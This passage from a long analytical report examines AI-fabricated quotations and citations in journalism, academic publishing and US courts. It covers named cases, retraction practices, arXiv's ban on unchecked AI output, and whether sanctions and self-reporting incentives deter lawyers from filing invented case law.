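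Edwards had an obvious interest in presenting the error as an accident, but his account is specific enough to act on. Shambaugh's blog was public, so a colleague could have searched it for each quotation in a few minutes. Fisher's note focuses on Ars's rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it is labeled. Edwards seems to have believed he was following that rule, because he and his colleague had written the article themselves. A reporter in his position needs a separate rule about where quotations come from.

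Ars had dismissed Edwards by the end of February. Its creative director told readers that the site had taken "the appropriate internal steps" and promised a public guide to how it uses AI. Edwards wrote that managers had asked him not to comment until they had commented, and after his dismissal he told Dupré that he was unable to comment. Readers would have learned very little about the cause of the error if he had stayed silent from the start.

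A month later the publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, who had edited leading newspapers in Belgium and the Netherlands and run the group's Irish business. He had been its "Journalism and Society" fellow since October 2025, writing about the state of the press. The Dutch newspaper NRC, which he used to edit, checked 53 of his pieces and found fake quotations in 15 (28%), according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). NRC's count is more informative than Fisher's assurance about "recent work" because it includes the number of pieces checked.

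Vandermeersch admitted the error and said he had relied on summaries from AI tools, "trusting they were accurate", as The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* reports. The Brussels Times' *Former De Standaard editor-in-chief suspended for using AI quotes* lists ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google among the tools and quotes him as saying, "I was not cautious enough." Mediahuis's chief executive replied that the company already had strict rules requiring care and human control, according to Briefly's *Mediahuis suspends Peter Vandermeersch after former Irish boss admits misuse of AI*. The *Irish Independent*, a Mediahuis paper, removed several of his articles.

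Some coverage blurred the difference between carelessness and invention. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) attributes the quotes to AI, but one of its captions states that the journalist "reportedly fabricated expert quotes", which most readers would take to mean that he made them up himself.

*AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026), records that the *New York Times* similarly presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. In all three cases, the journalist had a real source with real opinions, but the AI tool's rewording of those opinions ended up in quotation marks. This pattern, which nobody could have seen from Fisher's note alone, is a narrower problem than AI fabrication in general and easier to prevent.

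Edwards's job was to report on AI, so ignorance can't explain his error. Vandermeersch was also a very experienced journalist, and his seniority surprised the Columbia Journalism Review. Judges who send lawyers on courses about generative AI assume that the lawyers will check more once they know the risk. That may be true of someone like Schwartz in 2023, but a course would probably have done little for Edwards.

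More editing doesn't necessarily catch faulty quotations. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes a book that still contained 26 of them after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors can improve the sentences around a quotation many times without opening its source.

### When the writer is an impostor

The Blanchard case is different because whoever was behind the name set out to deceive. A just culture would not protect that person. But the editors who commissioned the articles made honest mistakes that other editors can learn from.

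Wired commissioned a feature on couples who marry in online worlds such as Minecraft. The writer replied to edits promptly and pleasantly. After publication, the writer could not supply the details Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the text through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human. Wired established the truth only by examining the details of the story, corresponding further with the writer and having its head of research investigate.

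An editor at another magazine had caught Blanchard earlier by asking for a reporting plan. Blanchard's answers mostly repeated the editor's own phrases. When the editor turned the pitch down and gave a made-up example of what would have worked, Blanchard offered to interview the person in the example.

The problem extended beyond one byline. Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that Business Insider withdrew 38 further essays and that the *Post* had linked the supposed author of one of them to Blanchard.

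Wired's account does not seem to have prevented a repeat. By July 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, had published a column by another fake author, and its editors became suspicious only when an invoice arrived in a different name. Donaldson and colleagues would call this passive learning, because the warning was public and specific but could help only if an editor read it, remembered it and acted on it before publication. A news organisation that verified every new contributor's identity when it commissioned the work would not have to rely on noticing a mismatched invoice.

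A publication can usefully explain an error without naming the person responsible. On 3 December 2026, in *We Got Hosed*, The Martello Journal (2026) apologised for publishing text that its editors were very confident a contributor had generated with AI. The editors had received an anonymous tip three days earlier. The contributor denied the allegation. The editors noted that they were not AI experts and declined to publish the contributor's name, but they still set out to explain how they thought it had happened, what they would do about it and what others might learn.

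Some outlets remove work because the writer used AI, whether or not it contains an invented fact. Tobitt's list includes a series that the Australian site Crikey took down because its author had used ChatGPT in editing, against a strict policy, and an academic's article that the *Sydney Morning Herald* removed after she admitted using AI to write it.

### How often do papers cite work that doesn't exist?

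Researchers have better figures for scholarship than for journalism, because software can compare a reference list with a database of publications. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University looked for invented references in papers indexed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* gives the results:

| Year of publication | Papers with fabricated references | Share |
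|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.04% |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.22% |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 1 in 277 | 0.36% |

The rate rose about tenfold in three years. Topaz's team used AI to separate real fabrications from harmless differences such as an abbreviated title, so the exact figures depend on how well that step worked. Sorting errors probably can't explain such a large increase.

Topaz and colleagues place the sharpest increase in fake references in mid-2024. Liu and colleagues report that the free version of ChatGPT at that time produced far fewer fake legal citations than its predecessors had. The two studies cover different fields, and papers take months to appear, so the timing is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that fake references spread because many more researchers used the tools, even as the tools made fewer mistakes.

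The rate was higher at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report that they checked 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed at least 100 invented citations. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports 51 affected papers, or about 1 in 95. Shmatko and colleagues work for GPTZero, which sells the detector they used, so they had a commercial reason to find fakes. Their figure isn't directly comparable with Topaz's because the two teams used different methods.

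At least three reviewers had assessed each of the 51 papers. Unless the authors added the fake citations after review, more than 150 reviews failed to stop them. That isn't very surprising, since reviewers mainly judge whether the methods and results are sound, and few look up every reference. GPTZero had also found 50 invented citations in papers still under review for another conference, ICLR 2026. Those were potentially near misses, because the organisers could still act on them before publication.

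A fake reference shows that a paper's authors did not check at least one source they claimed to rely on, though it doesn't prove that their findings are wrong. It also sends later readers looking for evidence that isn't there.

### What retraction notices explain

*Nature* has reported that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references. Publishers have publicly dealt with only a small share of these, slowly and with very different amounts of explanation. *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Who is to blame?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) recounts three retractions. Retraction Watch covers another in *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026), and its *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a paper that the publisher had not updated.

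| Publication | Time to retraction | Cause made public |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the ageing brain, *PNAS* | 9 months | Authors had Microsoft Copilot format the references and did not check them |
| Study of fertility in Hong Kong, *China Population and Development Studies* | 2 months | AI invented some of the references |
| Article on biased algorithms in medicine, *Journal of Medical Ethics* | 8 months | Author used AI to find and understand sources and did not check them |
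| Editorial on academic freedom, *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | 6 months | Editors who wrote it could not explain the fake references |
| Paper in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* | Not updated after a year | None |

The notice in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, is the most useful. The authors gave Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers PubMed assigns to individual papers, and asked for formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it produced could not be found in public databases. If the numbers were right, the authors had probably chosen real papers and the tool replaced them with nonexistent ones. Ordinary reference software avoids this by looking up each number. Researchers who read the notice learn not to use a chatbot for this task, which looks like harmless clerical work. The authors had also broken the journal's rules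 by publishing an AI-generated figure.

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* told readers less about its own part. It explained what the paper's only author, an American high-school student, had done wrong. It also reported evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, but refused to give details. Other journals could have used those details, because the manipulation may be how the paper got past the people checking it.

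Nobody has publicly established how the fake references got into the education journal's editorial. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) named both editors in September, when the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was already investigating. The publisher retracted the editorial in November. AI seems the likely cause, but because the editors could not account for the references, other editors can learn little from the case beyond the need to check their own work.

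The consequences for authors also vary. The Hong Kong study's senior author, a professor, asked the journal to retract it and stepped down as an associate dean. His university said that the first author, a doctoral student, would go through its disciplinary process. The retraction may be the heavier penalty, because it stays attached to the author's name.

The *DARU* paper cited a non-existent *Nature* article and credited it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retractions. A year of attention from Retraction Watch did not produce an update, so an ordinary reader who reports a fake reference may not get one either.

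Some readers are also afraid to report fabricated references. *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes an ecologist who could find no record of a study cited in a 2024 book chapter on restoring biodiversity. She spoke to Retraction Watch only on condition of anonymity because she feared retaliation from the chapter's authors. The publisher, Wiley, began an investigation. Discussions of blame usually focus on whether people will admit their own errors, but this ecologist was afraid to report someone else's.

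The editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars whom an author had falsely cited, though no rule required it (Retraction Watch, *Above and beyond*, 2026). In *Mata*, by contrast, Castel had to order the lawyers to write similar letters to judges.

Publishers can also check references automatically before they publish. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the health news site STAT that they already did so and had not found any fake references in their published papers. The checks make no extra work for authors whose references are real, and they let copy editors query a fake reference before it can cause a scandal. They can't detect when a real paper is cited for a finding it doesn't contain.

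### Bans for unchecked AI output

The strictest new penalty comes from arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who post unchecked AI output. After the ban, these authors can post a new paper only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it, according to Economist Writing Every Day. The Next Web calls the ban the first formal penalty of its kind by a major preprint platform.

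According to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, moderators need "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). Examples include references to papers that do not exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. This high threshold protects authors who merely mistyped a title or a year, but it also means that the rule mostly catches careless authors. An author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and the fake references, but leaves in a false account of what a real paper found, is unlikely to be caught.

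*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity specialists supported arXiv's ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. If arXiv catches few offenders, the threatened penalty has to be severe to deter the rest, so the few it catches are punished more harshly because many others escape.

Conferences can refuse the paper. NeurIPS policy treats an invented citation as grounds for rejecting or withdrawing a paper, according to a Korean summary of the GPTZero findings, *GPTZero, NeurIPS 2025 채택 논문에서 100건의 hallucinated citation 발견*. Rejection affects only that paper, whereas arXiv's ban also keeps the authors' other work off the server for a year.

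The ban applies to every listed author. This resembles the rule that a lawyer who signs a filing can't delegate the duty to check it, and it gives each author a reason to read the whole paper. But a graduate student who ran one experiment can lose a year of posting because a colleague used a chatbot for the literature review. Artigliere and Hamilton's test for lawyers rates each person's culpability separately, so it would probably treat the student and the colleague differently.

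Collective punishment may also discourage authors from correcting their own papers. Suppose one of five authors finds a fake reference a week after posting. ArXiv keeps earlier versions public, so uploading a corrected version would leave the evidence online, and telling the moderators could put all five at risk of a ban. The other four would have good reason to ask their co-author to keep quiet. The actual risk depends on how moderators treat people who come forward first, and arXiv could settle that by promising not to ban authors who correct a paper before anyone complains.

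## Has public punishment reduced AI fabrications in court?

Nobody has shown whether public punishment has reduced AI fabrications in court. The number of recorded cases has risen every year since *Mata*, which many judges and scholars take as proof that sanctions don't deter. But lawyers' use of AI has also risen, and judges and opponents have probably got better at spotting fakes, so the number could have risen even if sanctions made the average lawyer more careful.

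When *Mata* made the news, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

### Certainty, severity and speed

Deterrence theory assumes that potential offenders weigh the possible penalty against the possible gain. It holds that a penalty deters people when they expect to receive it (certainty), when it outweighs the gain (severity) and when it arrives soon after the offence (speed, or celerity). Rodriguez uses these three conditions to assess Rule 11. A penalty may deter both the person punished (*specific deterrence*) and everyone who hears about it (*general deterrence*). Castel wanted his order in *Mata* to do both.

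The certainty of punishment is the hardest condition to measure, because it depends on how often anyone notices a fabrication. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, roughly half the cases cited in a brief either did not exist or were wrongly labelled as Seventh Circuit decisions. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that the judges found the errors themselves, then asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed them. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case that Rodriguez describes, the trial judge issued an order drafted by the husband's lawyer without noticing that it cited two fake cases. They were discovered only when the wife appealed.

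Once a judge opens sanctions proceedings, a penalty is likely. Rodriguez compiled 50 federal cases in which judges considered Rule 11 sanctions against lawyers for AI fabrications. Of the 44 decided by the end of October 2025, 40 ended in a sanction of some kind. The actual sanction rate is lower, because Rodriguez left out cases where the judge only issued a warning.

Whether a lawyer is sanctioned also depends on the court. Most federal appeals circuits ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have done the same, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith when a judge raises the matter unprompted. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a lawyer filed three fake cases from his client, Michael Cohen, assuming another lawyer had found them. The judge found extreme carelessness at most and concluded that he could not impose sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*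 describes an appeals court where one judge wanted to sanction a creditor's lawyer but the majority declined.

The typical penalty is modest, though a lawyer who gets caught runs a small risk of a very large bill. The legal AI vendor Vaquill analysed 587 US decisions involving lawyers in the largest public database of such cases. Only 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. The largest bills are orders to pay the other side's legal fees, such as the $85,567.75 that Rodriguez reports in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts US sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 at no less than $145,000, but a reported $109,700 in combined sanctions made up about three-quarters of that.

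A lawyer who has been fined may also face consequences in later cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a Florida lawyer whom a federal judge in Wyoming had sanctioned because of eight fake cases. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there, partly because he had not shown that he had learned from his mistakes.

Courts act fairly quickly once they learn of a fabrication, and the longer delay probably comes before anyone notices it. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a Pennsylvania case on Rodriguez's list, a lawyer filed a brief on 5 May 2025, and the judge imposed $5,000 in fees on 6 October. In *Kasten Berry v. Stewart*, the judge ordered an explanation and decided less than four weeks later not to punish.

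Rodriguez argues for abolishing the 21-day safe harbour partly on grounds of speed and certainty. In a hypothetical example, a lawyer named Hal withdraws his fake cases within the 21 days, pays nothing, and makes the same mistake in his next brief. That could happen, but judges opened all 44 of those decided cases on their own initiative, and the safe harbour doesn't apply when they do. Rodriguez's list therefore can't be used to count lawyers like Hal, whose opponents never bring them before a judge.

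### What the case counts show

Rodriguez concludes that the present sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, citing the rising number of cases and the opinions of judges. Of the 50 cases on the list, judges decided one in 2023, six in 2024 and the other 43 later. An Indiana judge wrote that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent", and a judge in Washington State described a "tidal wave" of misconduct. But judges are badly placed to know whether sanctions deter, because they see the lawyers who are caught citing fake cases and not those who checked their briefs because they had read about *Mata*.

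Most other counts draw on the same database as Vaquill's, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. It lists court decisions worldwide that found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, though Charlotin warns that he does not track every fake citation. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill downloaded the list two days later and sorted the American entries involving lawyers by year.

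Those numbers can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The nearest substitute comes from a study of federal civil complaints. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) took a random sample of 200 complaints from each year and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Year | US database entries involving lawyers | Sampled complaints containing AI text |
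|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 14 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 207 | 10.5% |
| 2026 | 361 by 10 October | 18.0% (early in the year) |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 466 entries, 2.25 times the total for 2025. If AI-assisted filings also grew by a factor of 2.25, the error rate stayed the same. If they tripled, the error rate fell by a quarter, and sanctions may have helped. If they doubled, the error rate rose by an eighth.

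Shah and Levy's percentages grew by a factor of 1.7 between 2025 and early 2026. That is slower than the growth in entries, which would mean the error rate rose by about 30%. But the percentages are based on only 21 flagged complaints in one year and 36 in the next, so the true growth factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.8. The error rate may therefore have risen, stayed the same or fallen by up to a fifth.

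The substitute has other weaknesses. Shah and Levy's sample mixes lawyers with people representing themselves, and complaints usually cite fewer cases than briefs do. The detector, Pangram, can't identify a lawyer who gets citations from a chatbot but writes the prose unaided. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to Pangram as a proprietary black box, although Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI writing tools. *The New Pro Se* (2026) used a different method on complaints by self-represented people and estimated that AI had shaped 13.9% of those not written on a standard form. The general level is therefore believable, even if the growth from year to year is uncertain.

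The 2025 survey in which 54% of private-firm lawyers used generative AI puts another rough limit on growth in the number of users. Even if every remaining lawyer had started using it by 2026, that number would have grown by a factor of only 1.85. For AI use to have grown faster than the database, lawyers who already used AI must have used it for more of their work. They may well have done so, since Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025 cases with a lawyer on at least one side generated 23% more docket entries in their first six months than before AI, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document.

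From 2024 to 2025, database entries grew about fifteenfold while the share of complaints with AI text tripled. The difference is probably because more people were looking for fabrications, since lawyers are unlikely to have become five times as careless in a year. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, and a news report that Currier reposted describes lawyers who set up keyword alerts to find cases for him. Bloomberg Law adds that opponents had realized they could recover the cost of contesting fake citations, which gave them a reason to check.

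Decisions from past years are also still being added. Charlotin's database had 712 decisions in late December 2025. According to Demir, it had 2,203 by October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The total for those earlier years therefore grew by almost a third after they ended, and the total for 2026 will presumably do the same. Courts often rule months after a filing, so some of the 2026 entries also concern briefs from 2025.

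The number of cases Charlotin added to his list each day stopped growing after December 2025, while AI use was probably still spreading. He was adding five or six cases a day that month, then about 5.3 a day until mid-May 2026 and about 5.0 a day from then until October. Sanctions could have caused this by deterring fabrications, but so could Charlotin's workload, since he had told Bloomberg Law in December that keeping up the list was "starting to feel a bit too much". He also said in April, in an NPR report that Currier (2026) reposted, that the rate was still increasing.

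### Does a fine make checking worthwhile?

A brief with 20 AI-supplied citations has about a 22% chance of containing a fake case at the lowest fabrication rate Liu and colleagues measured, 1.23%. Nobody knows how likely a fake is to be caught, but if the chance is 10% and the penalty is $3,000, a lawyer who files without checking faces an expected fine of 0.22 × 0.10 × $3,000, or $66. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, the expected fine is $222.

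If checking a citation properly takes six minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking all 20 takes two hours and costs $600. At the lower fabrication rate, checking would be worthwhile only if the fine were about $27,000 or the chance of being caught rose from 10% to 91%. At the higher rate, a fine of about $8,100 would be enough. This calculation overstates the deterrent in one respect, because most recorded decisions involve no payment, but it also understates it, because the median doesn't reflect the rare huge award.

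A quick search to see whether each case exists might take only a minute, or $100 for the whole brief. That is cheap enough for the fine to matter at the higher fabrication rate. A lawyer who fears only the embarrassment of citing a non-existent case might therefore do the quick search and skip reading the cases. Calvert quotes the Fifth Circuit appeals court as observing in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations from real cases. In 933 of the matters Demir counted, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Punishment may have partly deterred lawyers, leading them to avoid the error that makes headlines but not the one that is harder to find. But AI tools connected to search would produce the same shift without any punishment.

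Checking citations is harder for lawyers with fewer resources. Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal databases may charge up to $100 per query. Free databases have gaps. CourtListener, the main free collection of American opinions, returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in the researchers' tests, so a lawyer without a subscription who finds nothing there still doesn't know whether the case is fake. One Canadian tribunal said that checking takes "a simple search", which was reasonable because a free public database holds nearly all recent Canadian judgments.

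Courts could therefore encourage lawyers to check their citations by making checks cheaper as well as by raising fines. The software Demir tested for matching a case to its holding costs a few cents per thousand questions. Lawyers would still have work to do, because the most cautious model rejected the correct holding about a quarter of the time, and a lawyer would have to look into each of those rejections.

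Publicity may deter lawyers from skipping checks, even though the fine alone can't. If exposure cost the lawyer $50,000 in lost clients and refused admissions (another assumption), the expected cost of not checking would be $1,100 even at the lower fabrication rate. That is well above the $600 cost of checking, and the fine would add little to it.

All of this assumes that lawyers make such a calculation. Schwartz didn't, because he thought there was no chance of an invented case, and no fine is large enough to deter someone who believes that. Any lawyers who became more careful after reading about *Mata* may have done so because they learned that chatbots invent cases, not because they feared punishment. An article that named no one and reported no punishment could have taught them that.

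### Who gets caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. She looked up the lawyers in each case and found that they worked at 129 firms or offices. Half were solo practices and another 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. Only 34 of the decisions identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

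Pfefferkorn's study does not show that small firms are nine times as careless as large ones. She points out that most American law practices are small, and she gives no figure for how many filings they produce. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing, though they don't catch them all. Calvert reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with invented citations.

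Pfefferkorn's explanation, drawn from lawyers' own accounts, fits small practices well. The lawyers describe heavy caseloads, unreliable work from colleagues and assistants, illness and caring for relatives. These pressures existed before AI, but a chatbot offers relief from them and adds a new way to make mistakes. Lawyers facing sanctions have a strong incentive to plead overwork, but the account is still plausible because a solo practitioner has nobody else to check a brief.

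If overwork is the main cause, higher fines may do little. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention, and a $27,000 fine would come close to that for many solo lawyers. But a lawyer who already has too little time for the work can only take fewer cases, give up AI or keep taking the risk. Pfefferkorn's own proposals mostly aim to inform lawyers. She suggests that every court require them to declare that they understand AI's fallibility, and that every state bar require training in AI research tools. She expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and cite fake cases anyway.

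People who represent themselves offer a crude comparison, because they have no licence or professional reputation to lose. In October 2025, Charlotin's database held 160 American cases involving them, and Pfefferkorn counted 114 involving lawyers. A year later, Vaquill counted 885 cases involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. The self-represented total was 5.5 times as large as the year before, and the lawyers' total 5.1 times. If the threat of professional disgrace strongly restrained lawyers, the gap in growth should be wider. However, Shah and Levy found that self-represented people were bringing a growing share of federal cases, 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year against a long-run average of about 11%. Adjusting for that growth would make the lawyers' record look slightly worse.

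### Lawyers caught more than once

Five lawyers, all working solo or in small firms, appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases. Four appeared in two cases each. The fifth, a family-court lawyer, appeared in four within 30 days and was reportedly giving up his licence.

Repeat offenders show that specific deterrence has failed only if they file another fabrication after being punished, or at least challenged. Someone who files four briefs with fake cases in the spring and hears from four judges in the autumn has not ignored a sanction. Specific deterrence did fail in *Bunce*, where the second ruling followed the first in the same case.

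The small number of repeat offenders also does not show that sanctions work. Bloomberg Law reported that about 90% of the decisions in the database at the end of 2025 dated from that year, so most of the punished lawyers had only had months to reoffend. If the chance of detection is 10%, as assumed above, a lawyer who filed one more fake case after being sanctioned would escape notice nine times out of ten.

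### How a study could measure deterrence

A researcher would need to count fabrications whether or not anyone had already caught them, by drawing filings at random from court dockets, looking up every citation and having a person confirm each apparent fake. Morgan Lewis did something similar for one group of lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that software could do the first pass for non-existent cases, since four of the five models they tested with their search system found more than 80% of them. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) argues for mandatory reporting of AI-related sanctions. Mandatory reporting would make the count of punished lawyers more complete, but it would still miss fabrications that nobody caught.

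The researcher would also need a comparison group. Judges are most likely to impose a harsh penalty after a run of bad cases, so the number of fabrications in one court might fall after a famous sanction even if the sanction had no effect. The split between the appeals circuits offers a better comparison. In New York, a judge acting on their own initiative can sanction lawyers only for bad faith, whereas in New Jersey negligence is enough. If certainty of punishment deters, AI-assisted briefs in New Jersey should contain fewer fabrications. However, many lawyers practise in both places, and *Mata* was a New York case, so New York lawyers may have been more alert from the start.

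A randomised trial would provide the most convincing evidence. When a lawyer opens a case, the court could send one of three notices at random: a standard notice, one that adds instructions for checking AI citations, or one that adds both the instructions and an account of a recent sanction. Researchers would then check the filings in all three groups for fabrications. A difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the instructions, and any further drop in the third would measure the effect of fear.

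The trial would have to be large. Assuming that 1% of filings contain a fabrication and that the threat halves that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 filings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single busy federal district could supply that many. The notices would cost almost nothing, and most of the expense would be checking the citations.

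## Does owning up cost less than being exposed?

Suppose a lawyer rereads a brief filed last week and finds that it cites a case that does not exist. Nobody else has noticed. Telling the court will certainly do the lawyer some harm. Staying silent probably won't, but the harm could be much greater if someone else finds the error.

*Fessing Up* (Washington State Bar News, 2025) explains that professional ethics require lawyers to correct a false statement of law they have made to a court. But nobody can enforce that duty while the error stays hidden, so it matters whether lawyers who obey it fare better than those who don't. Journalists and academics face much the same decision when they find a fake quotation or reference in something they have published.

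### When silence pays

Someone who cares only about their own losses will report an error if *R* < *p* × *E*, where *R* is the loss from reporting it, *E* is the loss from being exposed, and *p* is the chance that someone else exposes the error. Both losses include lost work and embarrassment as well as any fine.

If reporting an error costs $2,000 and being exposed costs $10,000, a person with a 10% chance of exposure loses $1,000 on average by staying silent, which is less than the cost of reporting. At a 30% chance, the average loss rises to $3,000, and reporting is cheaper. The break-even chance of exposure is the cost of reporting divided by the cost of exposure (*R*/*E*), or 20% in this example. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the two costs.

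| Change | Cost of reporting | Cost of exposure | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| Harsher treatment of exposed errors only | $2,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| Everyone treated twice as harshly | $4,000 | $20,000 | 20% |
| Reporters' costs triple, others' double | $6,000 | $20,000 | 30% |
| Leniency for people who confess once exposed | $2,000 | $4,000 | 50% |

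Harsher treatment encourages self-reports only if people who report themselves are spared most of it. If a court doubles the penalty for everyone, including those who self-report, the decision whether to self-report doesn't change.

A judge who is lenient with lawyers who confess when challenged gives them a good reason not to lie, but also reduces the penalty they risk by waiting to see whether anyone notices the error. In the example, a lawyer who plans to confess if caught does better to stay silent unless exposure is more likely than not. The judge can remove this incentive by treating lawyers who report their own errors even more leniently, but at a 10% chance of exposure, reporting would have to cost less than $400.

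The numbers are smaller with realistic fines. If 10% of fabrications are caught, as before, and the only penalty is the median US fine of $3,000, a self-report is worthwhile only if it costs less than $300, which is one hour of a lawyer's time at the rate used earlier. Adding $50,000 of lost business raises that limit to $5,300. But a self-report to a court is usually a public document with the lawyer's name on it, so it may also lose the lawyer some of that business.

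In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how an authority could reward self-reports without weakening deterrence. The authority charges people who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to lose by staying silent. If staying silent carries a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine, the penalty for reporting is just under $1,000. Offenders then do slightly better by reporting, while anyone deciding whether to break the rule still expects to lose about $1,000. According to Kaplow and Shavell, the authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

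This partly answers judges such as Manasco, who fear that leniency would tempt lawyers to take risks. A large discount need not do that if only lawyers who report their own errors get it. But a judge who wanted to copy the scheme wouldn't know how large to make the discount (90% in this example), because nobody knows the chance of exposure. The judge also controls only the fine. Clients, employers and licensing bodies can add their own penalties, and they haven't agreed to reduce them for lawyers who own up.

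The model also assumes people know they have made an error. A lawyer who vaguely suspects that a cited case is fake may prefer not to check, because confirming it would create a duty to report it. But plenty of people would report an error even when it harms them, because they think it is right or can't stand the worry. The model is much better at showing whether a policy encourages or discourages reporting than at predicting how many people will come forward.

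### A lawyer who noticed and said nothing

Zachariah Crabill had to decide whether to own up in Colorado in May 2023. He had filed a motion to set aside a judgment, a kind of motion he had never drafted before, citing cases from ChatGPT that he had not read. According to Colorado's Presiding Disciplinary Judge in *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023), Crabill discovered before the hearing that the cases were incorrect or fictitious, but he neither told the court nor withdrew the motion. When the judge hearing the motion raised concerns, Crabill blamed a legal intern. Six days after the hearing, he admitted in an affidavit that he had used ChatGPT.

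Crabill chose a bad time to risk staying silent, since a judge was about to discuss the motion with him in person. He was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve, for incompetence and lack of diligence as well as dishonesty, so we can't tell how much speaking up would have reduced the penalty. Falsely accusing the intern presumably made things much worse. ABA Journal's *Lawyers learn too late that chatbots aren't built to be accurate* reports that his firm fired him even though he had apologised to the judge, so an earlier confession might not have saved his job.

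### What judges say candour is worth

Two federal appeals courts said in 2026 that they would probably, or might, have been more lenient with a lawyer who told the truth.

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined the Texas lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). The judges had found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in her reply brief. When they asked her to explain, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges searched the free legal databases she named and could not find the quotations. When they asked directly whether she had used AI, she said she had, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, and the judges did not believe that explanation either.

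Elrod wrote that the court would likely have imposed lesser sanctions if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. That would have saved her at most $2,500. The benefit to her reputation would probably have been greater, because the opinion includes several pages of detailed criticism of her answers.

The opinion also contains some evidence against leniency. In June 2025, a magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case but imposed no fine, trusting that she had learned "the importance of diligence and candor". She filed the brief full of invented quotations about three months later.

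The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) involved a larger penalty. Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds represented a family seeking asylum. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments at their firm, and neither lawyer normally checked the citations. Two of the cases in the opening brief did not exist. The government's lawyers failed to mention this in their response.

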